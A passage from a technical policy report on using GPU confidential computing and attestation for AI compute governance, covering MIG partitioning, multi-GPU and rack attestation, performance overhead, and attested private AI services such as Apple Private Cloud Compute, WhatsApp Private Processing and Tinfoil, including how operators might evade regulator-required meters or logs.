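A law that required confidential mode on every AI chip would therefore end MIG rentals, which are useful to customers who cannot afford a whole GPU. The law could exempt divided chips, but this would create a loophole because one of the MIG sizes is the whole chip. An operator could turn MIG on, create a single full-size instance and rent it to one customer. The chip would count as divided, so the customer could use all its processors for one job without attestation. A better exemption would set a maximum size for each instance, but the regulator would then need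 some way to check the sizes.

The loophole would be less useful for large training runs, which need many GPUs to exchange data quickly. Nvidia does not support direct transfers between MIG instances on different GPUs, and its standard library for communication among GPUs, NCCL, does not work with MIG. A determined operator could still use GPUDirect RDMA, which Nvidia supports for MIG and which lets devices such as network cards access GPU memory directly. But an operator would probably find divided chips more convenient for running a finished model in secret than for training a large one.

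### What a chip-level report leaves out

If Nvidia allowed MIG in confidential mode but kept the H100's current attestation report, tenants sharing a chip would all receive reports with the same firmware hashes, signed with the same key. This would be true even if four tenants had instances with three, two, one and one compute slices.

These reports could be good evidence that the chip's firmware contains a usage meter. A meter that counted work on the whole chip would cover all four tenants, including any who never requested a report, but it would show only their combined usage. A reading of 1,000 units might mean that each tenant had used 250, or that one had used 970 and the others 10 each. A licence check that slowed the whole chip would also fail to distinguish between tenants, so one tenant's expired licence would slow down the other three.

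The reports would be much weaker evidence of a control that covers only one tenant, such as a logger in a virtual machine. The CPU's report would describe the virtual machine and the GPU's report would describe the chip, but neither would show which instance the virtual machine was using. A tenant with two virtual machines could show the regulator one with a logger and a small instance, while running the important job in the other, which had a larger instance and no logger.

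### What instance-level attestation would need

To tell the instances apart, a verifier would need each one to have its own identity. The chip could derive a key for every instance, much as the H100 derives its attestation key. One possible design, which is an illustration and not Nvidia's, is:

instance key = F(fused secret, firmware measurements, instance number, creation count)

where F is a one-way function and the creation count rises by one whenever an administrator creates an instance. Without that count, Tuesday's tenant could end up with the same key as Monday's. The chip would also sign a certificate for each instance key, so that a verifier could trace the key to a particular chip. The CPU's report would then have to include the instance key or its hash, to tie the instance to one virtual machine.

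The evidence would also have to include the partition layout, meaning the number of instances, their sizes and whether several virtual machines take turns on any of them. A measurement from start-up would soon be out of date, because an administrator can rearrange the instances while the chip is running. The firmware could instead log every creation and deletion and protect the log with an extend-only register. A verifier could then see that one large instance had replaced seven small ones. To learn when this happened, the verifier would also need the chip to have a trustworthy clock.

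Proving that the declared instances add up to the whole chip would be harder. The operator of the four-tenant chip might declare only the instances with two, one and one compute slices, and forward a genuine report for each. Every signature would be valid, but the three-slice instance, with about 43% of the processors, would stay hidden. To prevent this, the firmware could sign one statement that contained the verifier's nonce and accounted for every slice, used or unused. On a chip like the A100, the compute slices would have to add up to seven and the memory slices to eight. The statement has to list unused slices because some legitimate layouts leave a slice unused, and the verifier could not otherwise distinguish it from a hidden one.

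Tenants might object to such a statement because it would show each of them how much of the chip the others had rented. The chip could encrypt the full list for the regulator and give each tenant a report on only its own instance. But the driver in the tenant's virtual machine currently collects the H100's report, and no single tenant on a divided chip should be able to block the regulator's request. The regulator would therefore need another way to reach the chip, probably through the operator, and a rule for what happens when the operator fails to pass on a request.

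Handovers between tenants would have to change too. In confidential mode, the GPU will not start a new encrypted session with a driver until a reset has wiped the chip. If a divided chip worked the same way, the reset after one tenant left would interrupt all the others, so Nvidia would have to provide a way to wipe a single instance and prove it had been wiped. The tenants would also have to share the limited number of encrypted channels that the copy engines support.

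Even with all of this, the verifier would learn only which instances existed, not which customers were renting them. One customer could rent several instances under different names, which matters for any law that limits each customer's computing.

### Leaks between instances

Dividing a chip also risks leaking information from one tenant to another. In a side channel, a tenant learns something about a neighbour from indirect effects such as small delays. In a covert channel, two programs that should be isolated from each other use similar effects to exchange messages.

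Nazaraliyev and colleagues found both kinds of leak between MIG instances on the GH200. Programs in separate instances could exchange roughly 8,500 bits a second. A program in one instance could identify which of several language models a neighbour was running and estimate the length of the neighbour's prompts, with an average error of about five tokens (words or parts of words). A spying tenant could also learn something about a neighbour's CPU work, even when that neighbour was not using the GPU.

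Nvidia acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It called the leakage coarse-grained and said that tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attacks do not require shared NVLink. Nvidia is right that the leakage is coarse, since the attacks did not recover the text of prompts. But a tenant may have good reason to hide which model it runs and how heavily the model is used, and Nvidia markets MIG partly for its isolation.

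The tenants in these tests ran in containers that shared one driver, which was the strongest separation available because vGPUs do not support the GH200's Arm-based CPU. Tenants in separate virtual machines, each with its own driver, might leak less. A future confidential mode for MIG could also close some of these channels, but encrypting the data would not be enough, because delays can still reveal activity.

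This kind of leakage does not by itself disable a control that covers the whole chip. A meter in the firmware would keep counting both tenants' work even if one spied on the other. A leak could defeat the meter if it exposed the key that signs the readings, but these attacks revealed only patterns of activity. A flaw that let a tenant alter the shared firmware would be much more dangerous, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues did not report one.

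The covert channel would also be little help to two tenants who wanted to pass off one large training job as two small ones. Their instances would have to exchange model updates throughout the training. One full update to a model with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, is 16 billion bits, which would take about 22 days to send at 8,500 bits a second. The data centre's ordinary network would serve the tenants far better.

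## Servers and racks with many GPUs

Many AI models are too large for one GPU, so several GPUs work together as a group. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, has about 183 GB of usable memory. A model with 397 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, needs at least three B200s just to hold the parameters, and training takes much more memory than that.

In tensor parallelism, a common way to split a model across GPUs, each GPU computes a share of every layer. The GPUs must combine their partial results before any of them can start the next layer. They exchange this data over NVLink, through switch chips called NVSwitches.

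Eight valid attestation reports show that eight GPUs run approved firmware, but not that the GPUs are in the same server, that one virtual machine controls them all, or that nothing else is connected to the switches. This doesn't matter for some controls, such as a usage meter in each GPU's firmware. The meter would count that GPU's work whatever it was connected to, and a regulator could add up the readings. But enforcing a limit on how many chips may work on one job requires evidence about the connections. Tenants also care about the connections because their data travels over them.

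### Protected PCIe on Hopper

The H100's single-GPU confidential mode does not support direct communication between GPUs. For larger jobs on Hopper, Nvidia offers Protected PCIe mode, which gives a whole server, with eight GPUs and four switches, to one confidential virtual machine. The GPUs and the CPU still encrypt what they send each other, but the GPUs exchange data over NVLink unencrypted. Nvidia left these links unencrypted to improve performance, according to its launch announcement.

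The mode relies on exclusive use instead. No other tenant has a GPU on the same switches, so the main remaining risk is that someone with physical access taps the links, which is a concern for a tenant who distrusts the operator. Tapping would not affect a meter inside each GPU, but a control that sent messages between GPUs, such as a running total for the whole server, would have to sign them itself.

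According to Nvidia's 2025 release notes, Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled eight-GPU Hopper servers, and the tenant cannot change the encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. Each encrypted message between CPU and GPU needs a number that the sender has not used with the same key. If these numbers run out, transfers fail, so Nvidia advises tenants to restart the virtual machine from time to time. A regulator who watches for interruptions would have to allow for these restarts.

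### Encrypted links on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode that assigns up to eight of these GPUs to one confidential virtual machine and encrypts the links between them. But Nvidia's release notes from that month listed support for only one B200 per virtual machine. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. The reply was that support would come in a later release. A later post confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590.

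Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* lists the B200 as supported for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use in the first full release of Nvidia's design for confidential containers, from May 2026. A preview of Nvidia's notes for the next version adds the newer B300. Outside researchers have run the eight-GPU mode and measured its speed, which shows that it works, but they did not test its security.

### Vera Rubin, announced for a whole rack

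Nvidia presents Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, as a single security domain. In a press release, Nvidia (2026) said the rack encrypts data across its high-speed connections and provides hardware attestation to ensure the system is "tamper-proof". Attestation cannot prevent tampering by itself, since it only reports what the hardware has measured. Nvidia's documentation for confidential containers puts most physical attacks out of scope and recommends physically secure data centres.

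If the rack works as described, a tenant could run a job on 72 GPUs inside one protected area, nine times as many as on a Blackwell server. So far, the evidence for this is an announcement. Shipments were due to begin in autumn 2026, and the press release says that many of the features it describes "will be offered on a when-and-if-available basis". It names eleven cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, but not the chips they will use it on. Neither the May release of the container design nor the preview of the next version lists Vera Rubin as supported. Working software for Blackwell's encrypted links arrived after the white paper that described them, so a regulator should wait for Nvidia's release notes before writing a rule that depends on the rack.

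### Combining CPU, GPU and switch evidence

A tenant with several GPUs needs a report from the CPU and one from each GPU. Intel describes how its service checks them together:

1. A client program in the confidential virtual machine gets a report from the CPU. It also asks the Nvidia driver for a report and a certificate chain from each GPU.
2. The client sends everything to Intel's service, with at most eight GPUs per request.
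3. Intel checks the CPU report and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia's service, which compares them with the reference values.
4. Nvidia sends back a signed result. It contains a single pass or fail for the whole list, followed by details for each GPU.
5. Intel checks the certificate on Nvidia's result and places the result inside its own signed one, next to the findings about the CPU.

Intel can also use a local copy of Nvidia's verifier, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. In the standard arrangement, Intel issues no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. A regulator who required a fresh result every hour would therefore need to excuse failures that the operator did not cause.

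The joint result does not prove that all the parts are in one machine. In Intel's sample, the GPUs return the same nonce, which shows they answered the same request. But Intel's design allows the GPUs to be on a remote server, and a client could in principle pass the nonce to a GPU elsewhere. To rule this out, the verifier has to trust the client and the driver that collected the reports, so the CPU's measurements need to cover both.

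For Protected PCIe, the evidence should also cover the four switches. Nvidia's attestation for this mode measures them along with the GPUs, and Nvidia has a separate verifier program for the mode. But Intel's description of its service covers only the CPU and the GPUs, and its sample GPU result has no entry for a switch. A regulator who used Intel's service to check a Protected PCIe server would probably have to collect the switch evidence separately.

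A rack would take more work to check. At eight GPUs per request, checking 72 GPUs would take nine requests to Intel's service, and the verifier would have to make sure that the nine lists together included every GPU exactly once.

### When a device is missing from the evidence

Suppose a regulator requires a usage meter in the firmware of all eight B200s in a server. The operator, who is also the tenant, loads an old firmware release without the meter on one GPU and changes the client so that it omits that GPU's report. Nvidia's service receives seven good reports and returns a pass, which is correct but covers only those seven GPUs. The eighth GPU, with one-eighth of the server's computing power, runs unmetered.

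Intel's standard client software makes such an omission less likely, because it collects reports from every supported GPU it finds. The C version stops with an error if it finds any unsupported GPU. To omit a GPU, an operator would have to modify the client, which the CPU's measurements might reveal, or keep the GPU out of the virtual machine, so that even an unmodified client could not find it.

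The regulator can catch both tricks by checking each entry's device identifier against an inventory of the server, instead of relying on the overall pass. Protected PCIe makes this easier because there should always be eight GPUs and four switches. A device can also go missing by accident. Nvidia warned in its 2025 release notes that an older Hopper firmware, version 1.6.0, made GPUs and switches more likely to drop off the PCIe bus when the server was turned off and on. A reboot brings them back, and version 1.7.0 fixed the fault.

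Without the CPU's report, the regulator cannot check the program that chose which GPUs to list, or anything else in the virtual machine. If a switch's report is missing on a Hopper server, unencrypted data may be passing through an unchecked device. Encryption on Blackwell should reduce that risk, but an unchecked switch could still connect GPUs that the operator has not declared. If each switch signed a list of the GPUs on its ports, the verifier could compare that list with the GPU reports and find any undeclared GPUs.

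### How tenants can share a server

Nvidia's documents appear inconsistent on whether several tenants can use one server in confidential mode. Its August 2025 release notes list new support for several confidential virtual machines on a server, each with its own GPU. But *Supported Platforms*, part of the documentation for confidential containers, requires all GPUs on a server to go to one virtual machine, for both single-GPU and multi-GPU passthrough.

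Taken literally, the rule cannot apply to single-GPU passthrough on an eight-GPU server, because a virtual machine with one GPU cannot also have all eight. Other pages in the same documentation give a narrower rule. The overview and Nvidia's notes for version 1.0.0 require every GPU on the server to be in confidential mode, but they require one virtual machine to have all the GPUs only for multi-GPU passthrough. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives the example of a Dell server with eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs in single-GPU passthrough. The narrower rule is almost certainly correct, and the preview of version 1.1.0 announces no change to it.

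The container documentation covers one packaged way to run confidential work using Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. The 2025 release notes cover Nvidia's GPUs and drivers more generally. An operator who sets up virtual machines without Nvidia's container design doesn't have to follow the container rules, but still needs a combination that the hardware and driver support.

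| Arrangement | GPUs per virtual machine | Can tenants share the server? | Links between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Yes | Not available | Supported |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | No | Unencrypted | Supported |
| Blackwell B200, single GPU | 1 | Yes | Not available | Supported |
| Blackwell B200, several GPUs | Up to 8 (all 8 in the container design) | Not in the container design | Encrypted | Supported |
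| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to 72 in one security domain | Not yet documented | Encrypted | Announced |

A Hopper customer who wants four attested GPUs that can communicate directly therefore has to rent eight. Nertney and Mandakolathur's phrase "up to eight" may mean that Blackwell allows smaller groups, but the container design does not allow them.

When eight tenants share a server, the regulator needs a report from each of their virtual machines. If one tenant refuses, the other seven reports are still valid but don't cover the eighth GPU. The requirement to put every GPU in confidential mode doesn't solve this, because it is a condition for Nvidia's support and no GPU's report shows whether it was met. The 2025 release notes give a driver setting for servers where a virtual machine has a single GPU with the mode off. This suggests that an operator outside the container design may be able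 to run such a machine next to confidential ones.

Racks may eventually be shared too. Nvidia's notes for the GB300 NVL72, an existing rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, describe dividing it into several user partitions. By default, a GPU must reset before it moves to another partition, according to Nvidia's driver notes. If Vera Rubin's confidential mode allows partitions, a verifier will need to know the current layout, as it would on a chip divided by MIG. This should be easier than with MIG because each whole GPU has its own identity key.

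### The measured cost of confidential mode

For Hopper, the 2025 release notes give one figure for Protected PCIe, a slowdown of up to 10% with version 2.26.2 of the NCCL communication library. Nvidia fixed the problem in the next version, so the figure reflects a software fault and is a poor guide to the mode's normal slowdown.

The evidence for Blackwell is much better. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with confidential mode on and off on a server with eight B200s and Intel CPUs. They kept the disks, models and GPUs the same in each pair of runs. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they also report several large ones. Nvidia published its own test of a B300 server in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

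| Workload | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Running Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less output per second |
| Running Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 B200 | Typically about 1% less, at worst 6.5% |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 4 B200s | 1.5% less |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 8 B200s | 2.8–3.6% less |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 B200s | 14.4% less |
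| Running Qwen3.5-397B, Nvidia's test | HGX B300 server | 1.0–7.5% less |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 13% more time per step |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% more time per step |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 11% more time per step |

Nvidia's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen combinations of prompt length and workload in its table reached that level. The average loss was just under 4%. This is still small, but an operator should plan for it rather than the 2% loss that the headline figure implies.

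The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from communication. Each command from the CPU to a single GPU took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on, an increase of about 12 microseconds. A language model produces its output in small steps, and in one test with a popular serving program, vLLM, each step needed about 185 commands:

185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

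The step took 4.51 milliseconds with the mode off, so the extra commands made it about 50% longer. If the software records many commands in advance and sends them to the GPU as one batch, most of the added time disappears.

The largest losses in the table have a related cause. With confidential mode off, the serving program SGLang copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. Confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy to finish. At the heaviest load tested, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which removed nearly all the loss. Standard versions of the serving programs did not yet include this change.

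Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Encryption reduced the speed of large transfers between GPUs by 11–18% and made very small ones take about four times as long. The slowdown affects training most, because the GPUs exchange so much data at every step. It also explains the 14.4% loss for short answers. Processing the prompt requires a burst of communication between GPUs, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. With longer answers, the loss was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, and four GPUs still produced 94% as much output as eight. With short answers, the loss on four GPUs was still about 15%.

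### What the cost means for operators

A rule requiring operators to leave confidential mode on seems manageable for those who mainly run trained models, provided they have time to update their software first. Without the update, an operator could lose more than a third of a GPU's output and would have good reason to object. A regulator could therefore phase the rule in and publish a list of software versions that perform well in confidential mode.

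*Reference Implementations* states that Nvidia's confidential computing features are free for research and trials but need a paid licence for production use. If the law made confidential mode compulsory, every operator would have to buy this licence from Nvidia, so the regulator would want to settle the price first. Engineers would also lose the tools they use to find slow spots in a program, because confidential mode disables detailed timing on the GPU. They could use developer mode instead, but attestation fails in that mode, so the rule would need to allow some time out of compliance.

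Frequent checks might add to the overhead. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and does not affect later requests. A regulator would want it more often, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes.

At the measured rates, a 30-day training run on a single server would take about 34 days with 16-bit numbers and 37 days with 8-bit numbers. A developer who rents by the day would pay for the extra time, and one racing competitors might care even more about the delay.

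The largest training runs use many servers, and how much confidential mode slows them down is unknown. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly through GPUDirect RDMA, but Nvidia does not support this in confidential mode, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not test this route, but they measured its last step, from CPU to GPU. In one comparison, these transfers ran at 3.5 GB a second with the mode on and 51.6 GB a second with it off. A developer with thousands of GPUs could reasonably reject the single-server figures as an estimate of its own slowdown.

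A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, may eventually solve this problem. It lets a confidential virtual machine exchange encrypted data directly with a GPU or network card, without copying everything through a shared buffer. The CPU, GPU and network card would all need to support it. In June 2026, the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

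## Private AI services in which many users share one attested program

In a chat service, users share an accelerator through one inference program, the software that runs a trained model. The chip is not partitioned, and users do not supply their own software.

Three services use attestation to show their users which program is running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta operates, summarises messages and suggests wording. Tinfoil sells access to AI models, mainly through software that developers build into their own products. All three companies promise that even they cannot read what users send.

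A tenant who rents an H100 can check that it is running the tenant's own software. Users of a shared private AI service have to judge a program that the operator wrote or chose, so they need to know what the program does as well as which program it is. A regulator would be in much the same position as these users.

### From a user's phone to the model

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta last updated in October 2026, describes what happens when a user asks for a summary of unread messages:

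1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay hides the phone's internet address, so Meta picks a server without knowing who is asking.
3. The phone sends a nonce. Software in the server's confidential virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys and asks the AMD processor for a signed report. The report contains the launch measurements, along with hashes that tie it to the nonce and the new public key.
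4. The phone checks the signature, the nonce, the public key and the firmware version. It also checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has logged the software and that Meta has not revoked it.
5. If every check passes, the phone encrypts the messages and sends them. The virtual machine decrypts them, gets a summary from a model in another attested virtual machine, and returns it.

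Because the report contains the public key's hash, Meta cannot forward a genuine report to the phone and then decrypt the messages on an ordinary server.

According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's original design statement from 2024, a user's device receives a short list of servers that are likely to be available. The device encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log.

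A Tinfoil user's software checks a router, an attested program that reads each request and forwards it to a suitable model. The router checks the attestation of every virtual machine that runs a model. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* explains that the list of approved code for each model is part of the router's own measured program. Tinfoil therefore cannot switch a model to different code without releasing a new router with a different measurement.

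### Transparency logs and reproducible builds

A matching hash is useful only if somebody knows what the software does. Each service therefore records its releases in a transparency log, a public list whose keeper can add entries but should not be able to edit existing ones unnoticed. Users' devices do not send data to a server whose software is missing from the log. The operator can still release a harmful version, but it cannot use that version on real users without leaving a public record.

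Many logs use a Merkle tree to make editing detectable. The keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single root hash remains. For a log with four entries:

root = H( H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)) )

Changing any entry changes the root of the tree. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the log's keeper has to supply only about 20 hashes, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below. Outsiders can save old roots and use them to check that the log still contains every earlier entry.

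WhatsApp's log is simpler. Meta describes it as a list without a Merkle tree, in which Cloudflare numbers, timestamps and signs each entry. The phone checks Cloudflare's signature, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to sign an entry and then hide it from everyone else.

To connect a hash to readable source code, the developer needs a reproducible build as well as a log, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file. Tinfoil publishes the code that runs inside its protected virtual machines. GitHub's servers compile the code and record the expected measurement in Sigstore, a public log that the Linux Foundation manages. An auditor can repeat the build and compare the result, while an ordinary user's software looks up the logged measurement, which is much faster.

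Apple and Meta release compiled programs, which are harder to examine than source code. Apple committed to publishing each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant software update comes out first. A release could therefore handle users' data for almost three months before outsiders could inspect it. A regulator would probably want to see a new version before it was used.

| Service | Main hardware | Public log | What outsiders can inspect |
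|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips; since 2026 also Nvidia GPUs and Intel CPUs at Google Cloud | Append-only log of every release | Compiled programs and some source code |
| Private Processing | AMD CPUs and Nvidia GPUs | List that Cloudflare signs | Compiled programs, but not models or system prompts |
| Tinfoil | AMD or Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs | Sigstore | Source code with reproducible builds |

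Meta logs the hashes of its private models and of its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with each request. A regulator could tell from the log that Meta had changed a model, but would need access to the model to learn what the change did.

### Checking a filter, a usage log or an access rule

An auditor could use the phone's procedure to check for a legally required control. The operator would put the control in the inference program, and reviewers would examine the code and approve its hash. The auditor would then connect as a user does, send a nonce and compare the returned measurement with the approved hash. The auditor would not need to see anyone's prompts.

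Tinfoil's router already keeps a usage log of this kind, built for billing. For each request to a language model, the router records the time, the model, the customer's account key, and the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. Tinfoil says the log does not include the text of the prompt or the answer. Because the code that creates the records is public and measured, an auditor can confirm what they contain and when the router sends them.

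However, the records go to Tinfoil's billing system, which is closed source and runs outside the protected area. Attestation can show that the router sent a record, but not that Tinfoil kept it. Gloria Z suggests having the measured program add regular summaries of its work to a tamper-evident log, so an auditor could notice missing or altered entries.

The measured program could also enforce access rules. In Gloria Z's example, it accepts a request only if the user has a signature from an authorisation service or a zero-knowledge proof of age. The proof shows that an identity checker has confirmed the user is old enough, without revealing who the user is. To address misuse, she proposes that every prompt pass through a safety filter and that a second private system decide what to do about flagged requests.

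A filter is harder to audit than a usage log. If the filter is an AI model, its hash can confirm that it is the approved model but reveals little about how well it recognises dangerous requests. The auditor would have to test the model, but WhatsApp's rule of keeping models private would prevent this unless Meta made an exception.

An attested program can also send data out of the protected area if its code allows it. When an answer needs current information, WhatsApp's assistant can write a web search query and send it to Meta unencrypted. Meta limits the assistant to five queries per prompt, of up to 100 characters each, and lets users see the queries or turn searching off. Reviewers therefore have to check what data the code sends out as well as what controls it contains.

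Anonymous routing, which these companies designed to protect users, could help an auditor as well. If an operator cannot distinguish the auditor from an ordinary user, it cannot direct the auditor to a specially prepared server. Imagine that 5% of a service's servers still run an older release, logged and unexpired, that lacks the usage log. If each connection reaches a random server, then the chance that 60 connections find at least one of them is:

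1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

An auditor could also collect evidence from volunteers. WhatsApp lets users turn on and export reports that contain the attestation evidence for their own requests. These reports also contain the user's messages, so volunteers would need a way to remove the messages before sharing the rest.

On servers that run the approved program, the control covers every user, which is simpler than checking each tenant on a divided chip.

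### The Trail of Bits audit

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review Private Processing in February 2025, before its launch (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*). Six consultants spent 12 working weeks on the review, with two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had access to the source code and the servers, and assumed that an attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and Nvidia's firmware, so the audit provides more evidence about Meta's software than about the chips it runs on.

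Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's Private Inference and rated eight as high severity. Two of the eight involved inputs that the measurement left out. The virtual machine loaded a settings file after the processor had taken the measurement, and a malicious insider could have used those settings to make the approved program load other code. The virtual machine also accepted unmeasured tables from the host computer that describe the available hardware, and false tables could have exposed protected memory. According to the company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the attestation report would have remained valid in both cases.

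Meta now checks the settings and rejects dangerous ones. A new start-up program verifies the hardware tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

The phone's checks also had problems. The original report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one virtual machine could have copied its report and keys and used them to run a fake server indefinitely. The phone also accepted the patch level reported by the firmware, which compromised firmware could falsify. Meta added a nonce and now compares the patch level with a certificate signed by AMD.

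The audit also found that the virtual machines running the models did not verify the GPU's attestation. Meta's current design includes this check, and the virtual machine shuts down if the GPU fails it.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, including six of the eight serious ones. It partly fixed four more, including the other two serious ones. It chose not to fix the remaining eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. One of the serious problems was that outsiders could not rebuild the virtual machine's software from public source code. Trail of Bits wrote in 2026 that Meta had made progress on this but that full reproducibility was still difficult.

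### Measurement completeness

The missing settings and hardware tables are examples of incomplete measurement. A measurement is complete if it covers everything that could change the behaviour the verifier cares about. If an input has to stay outside the measurement, the measured program should treat it as hostile and reject unsafe values.

What counts as complete therefore depends on the verifier. Trail of Bits looked for ways to expose users' messages. A setting that turned off a usage log would not expose any, so a privacy audit could reasonably ignore it, but a regulator could not. A regulator can reuse much of a commercial audit, but someone still has to search the code for ways to disable the required control.

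Tinfoil's design shows how to extend a measurement to files that load later. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the command line that starts the kernel. The command line contains the hash of a configuration file, and that file contains the root of a Merkle tree built from the model's weights:

measurement → command line → hash of configuration → root hash of model weights

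At start-up, the measured software checks the configuration file against its hash. The kernel then checks each block of the weights against the root hash as it reads the block from disk. If someone replaces the model, the blocks no longer match and the server rejects them. An auditor can therefore verify a very large model without the processor measuring all of it at launch.

### Launch state and running state

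Even a complete measurement describes the software only as it was at launch. WhatsApp's server produces a new report for every connection, but the measurement inside it may be days old.

All three companies narrow this gap by making the running software hard to change. Apple leaves out remote login and debugging tools, and its servers run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. Nobody can add to the approved code while the server is running. Meta loads the inference program once, at start-up, and must restart the virtual machine to change it. Tinfoil mounts its software disks as read-only.

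With these restrictions, a launch measurement is much better evidence of what runs later than it would be on an ordinary server, where an administrator could log in and stop a program. A bug can still defeat these restrictions. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that a researcher earned a $150,000 bounty for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute's start-up checks, which allowed tampering with a server.

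Companies pay such bounties to find and fix flaws. An operator trying to evade a regulator might instead keep a flaw secret and use it to stop the usage log.

Once someone reports a flaw, the operator can revoke the affected release. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours. A server that presents an old list could therefore hide a revocation from users' phones for at most about a day. Logged software also expires, within weeks for the virtual machine's base software and within months for models. But Meta decides what to revoke, and it does so to protect users' privacy, so a regulator would need its own list of releases that no longer satisfy the law.

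### Commercial demand and existing chips

This approach has one large advantage over new governance hardware: companies are already paying for it. In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Google has its own service, Private AI Compute, and Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that the company has published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Demand is also spreading beyond GPUs. In IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), AMD describes Google's TPU 8tx as the first cloud system of its kind with hardware-enforced confidential computing. (TPUs are Google's own AI accelerators.)

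A regulator could therefore require a filter or usage log in a service like these without waiting for a new chip. The operator would have to change its software and submit it for review, but the attestation, the public log and the client's checks already exist. A company with none of them would have considerable work to do, as the Trail of Bits findings show.

Companies will not pay for everything a regulator needs. Gloria Z points out that a company gains little from defending its service against extremely determined attackers. Meta's threat model excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers, which is sensible for a messaging app, but treaty inspectors might consider it a serious possibility.

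### Work outside the attested program

The biggest limit of this method is that it doesn't cover everything the operator can run. As Gloria Z notes, the operator can still run an unmonitored model in a second virtual machine on the same computer. The operator can also use a separate server that takes no requests from the public.

A transparency log would not reveal a secret training run. The log lists software releases, but not how many machines run them or for how long. It is effective because users' devices connect only to software it lists, but a secret training run has no users. Customers who want an unfiltered model could also choose an app that doesn't check the log.

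The method therefore works best for rules about a particular service, such as a requirement that a public chatbot filter certain requests. For rules about all of a company's computing, the regulator would also need to know about the hardware.

Some of these services already publish part of that information. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service. Meta logs the identities of its authorised servers. When one of Tinfoil's protected virtual machines starts, it obtains a web certificate that contains a hash of its attestation report. Public logs record the certificate, and therefore every start-up, although Tinfoil offers no supported tool for searching these records. A regulator with a complete inventory of a company's chips could compare it with such records and ask what the remaining chips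 were doing.

The second virtual machine is a different problem because it runs on hardware already in the ledger. Apple's design may help. On Apple's own chips, the attestation includes all the code on the server, so an unreported program cannot run next to the approved one. At Google Cloud, Apple also counts the host's operating system as trusted code that outsiders should be able to inspect. If the attestation covers the software that starts virtual machines, a regulator could require a version that starts only approved ones. Apple said in June that it would phase in its full protections at Google Cloud over a summer preview.

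If the host's software is not attested, a regulator could look for physical signs of other work. Gloria Z suggests monitoring power use and network traffic, or requiring a GPU at random times to do a quick calculation with the approved model's weights. If the weights had been removed to make room for another job, the GPU could not finish in time. She adds that researchers have so far tested such protocols only with a small model running on a CPU.

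## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence and the location of chips

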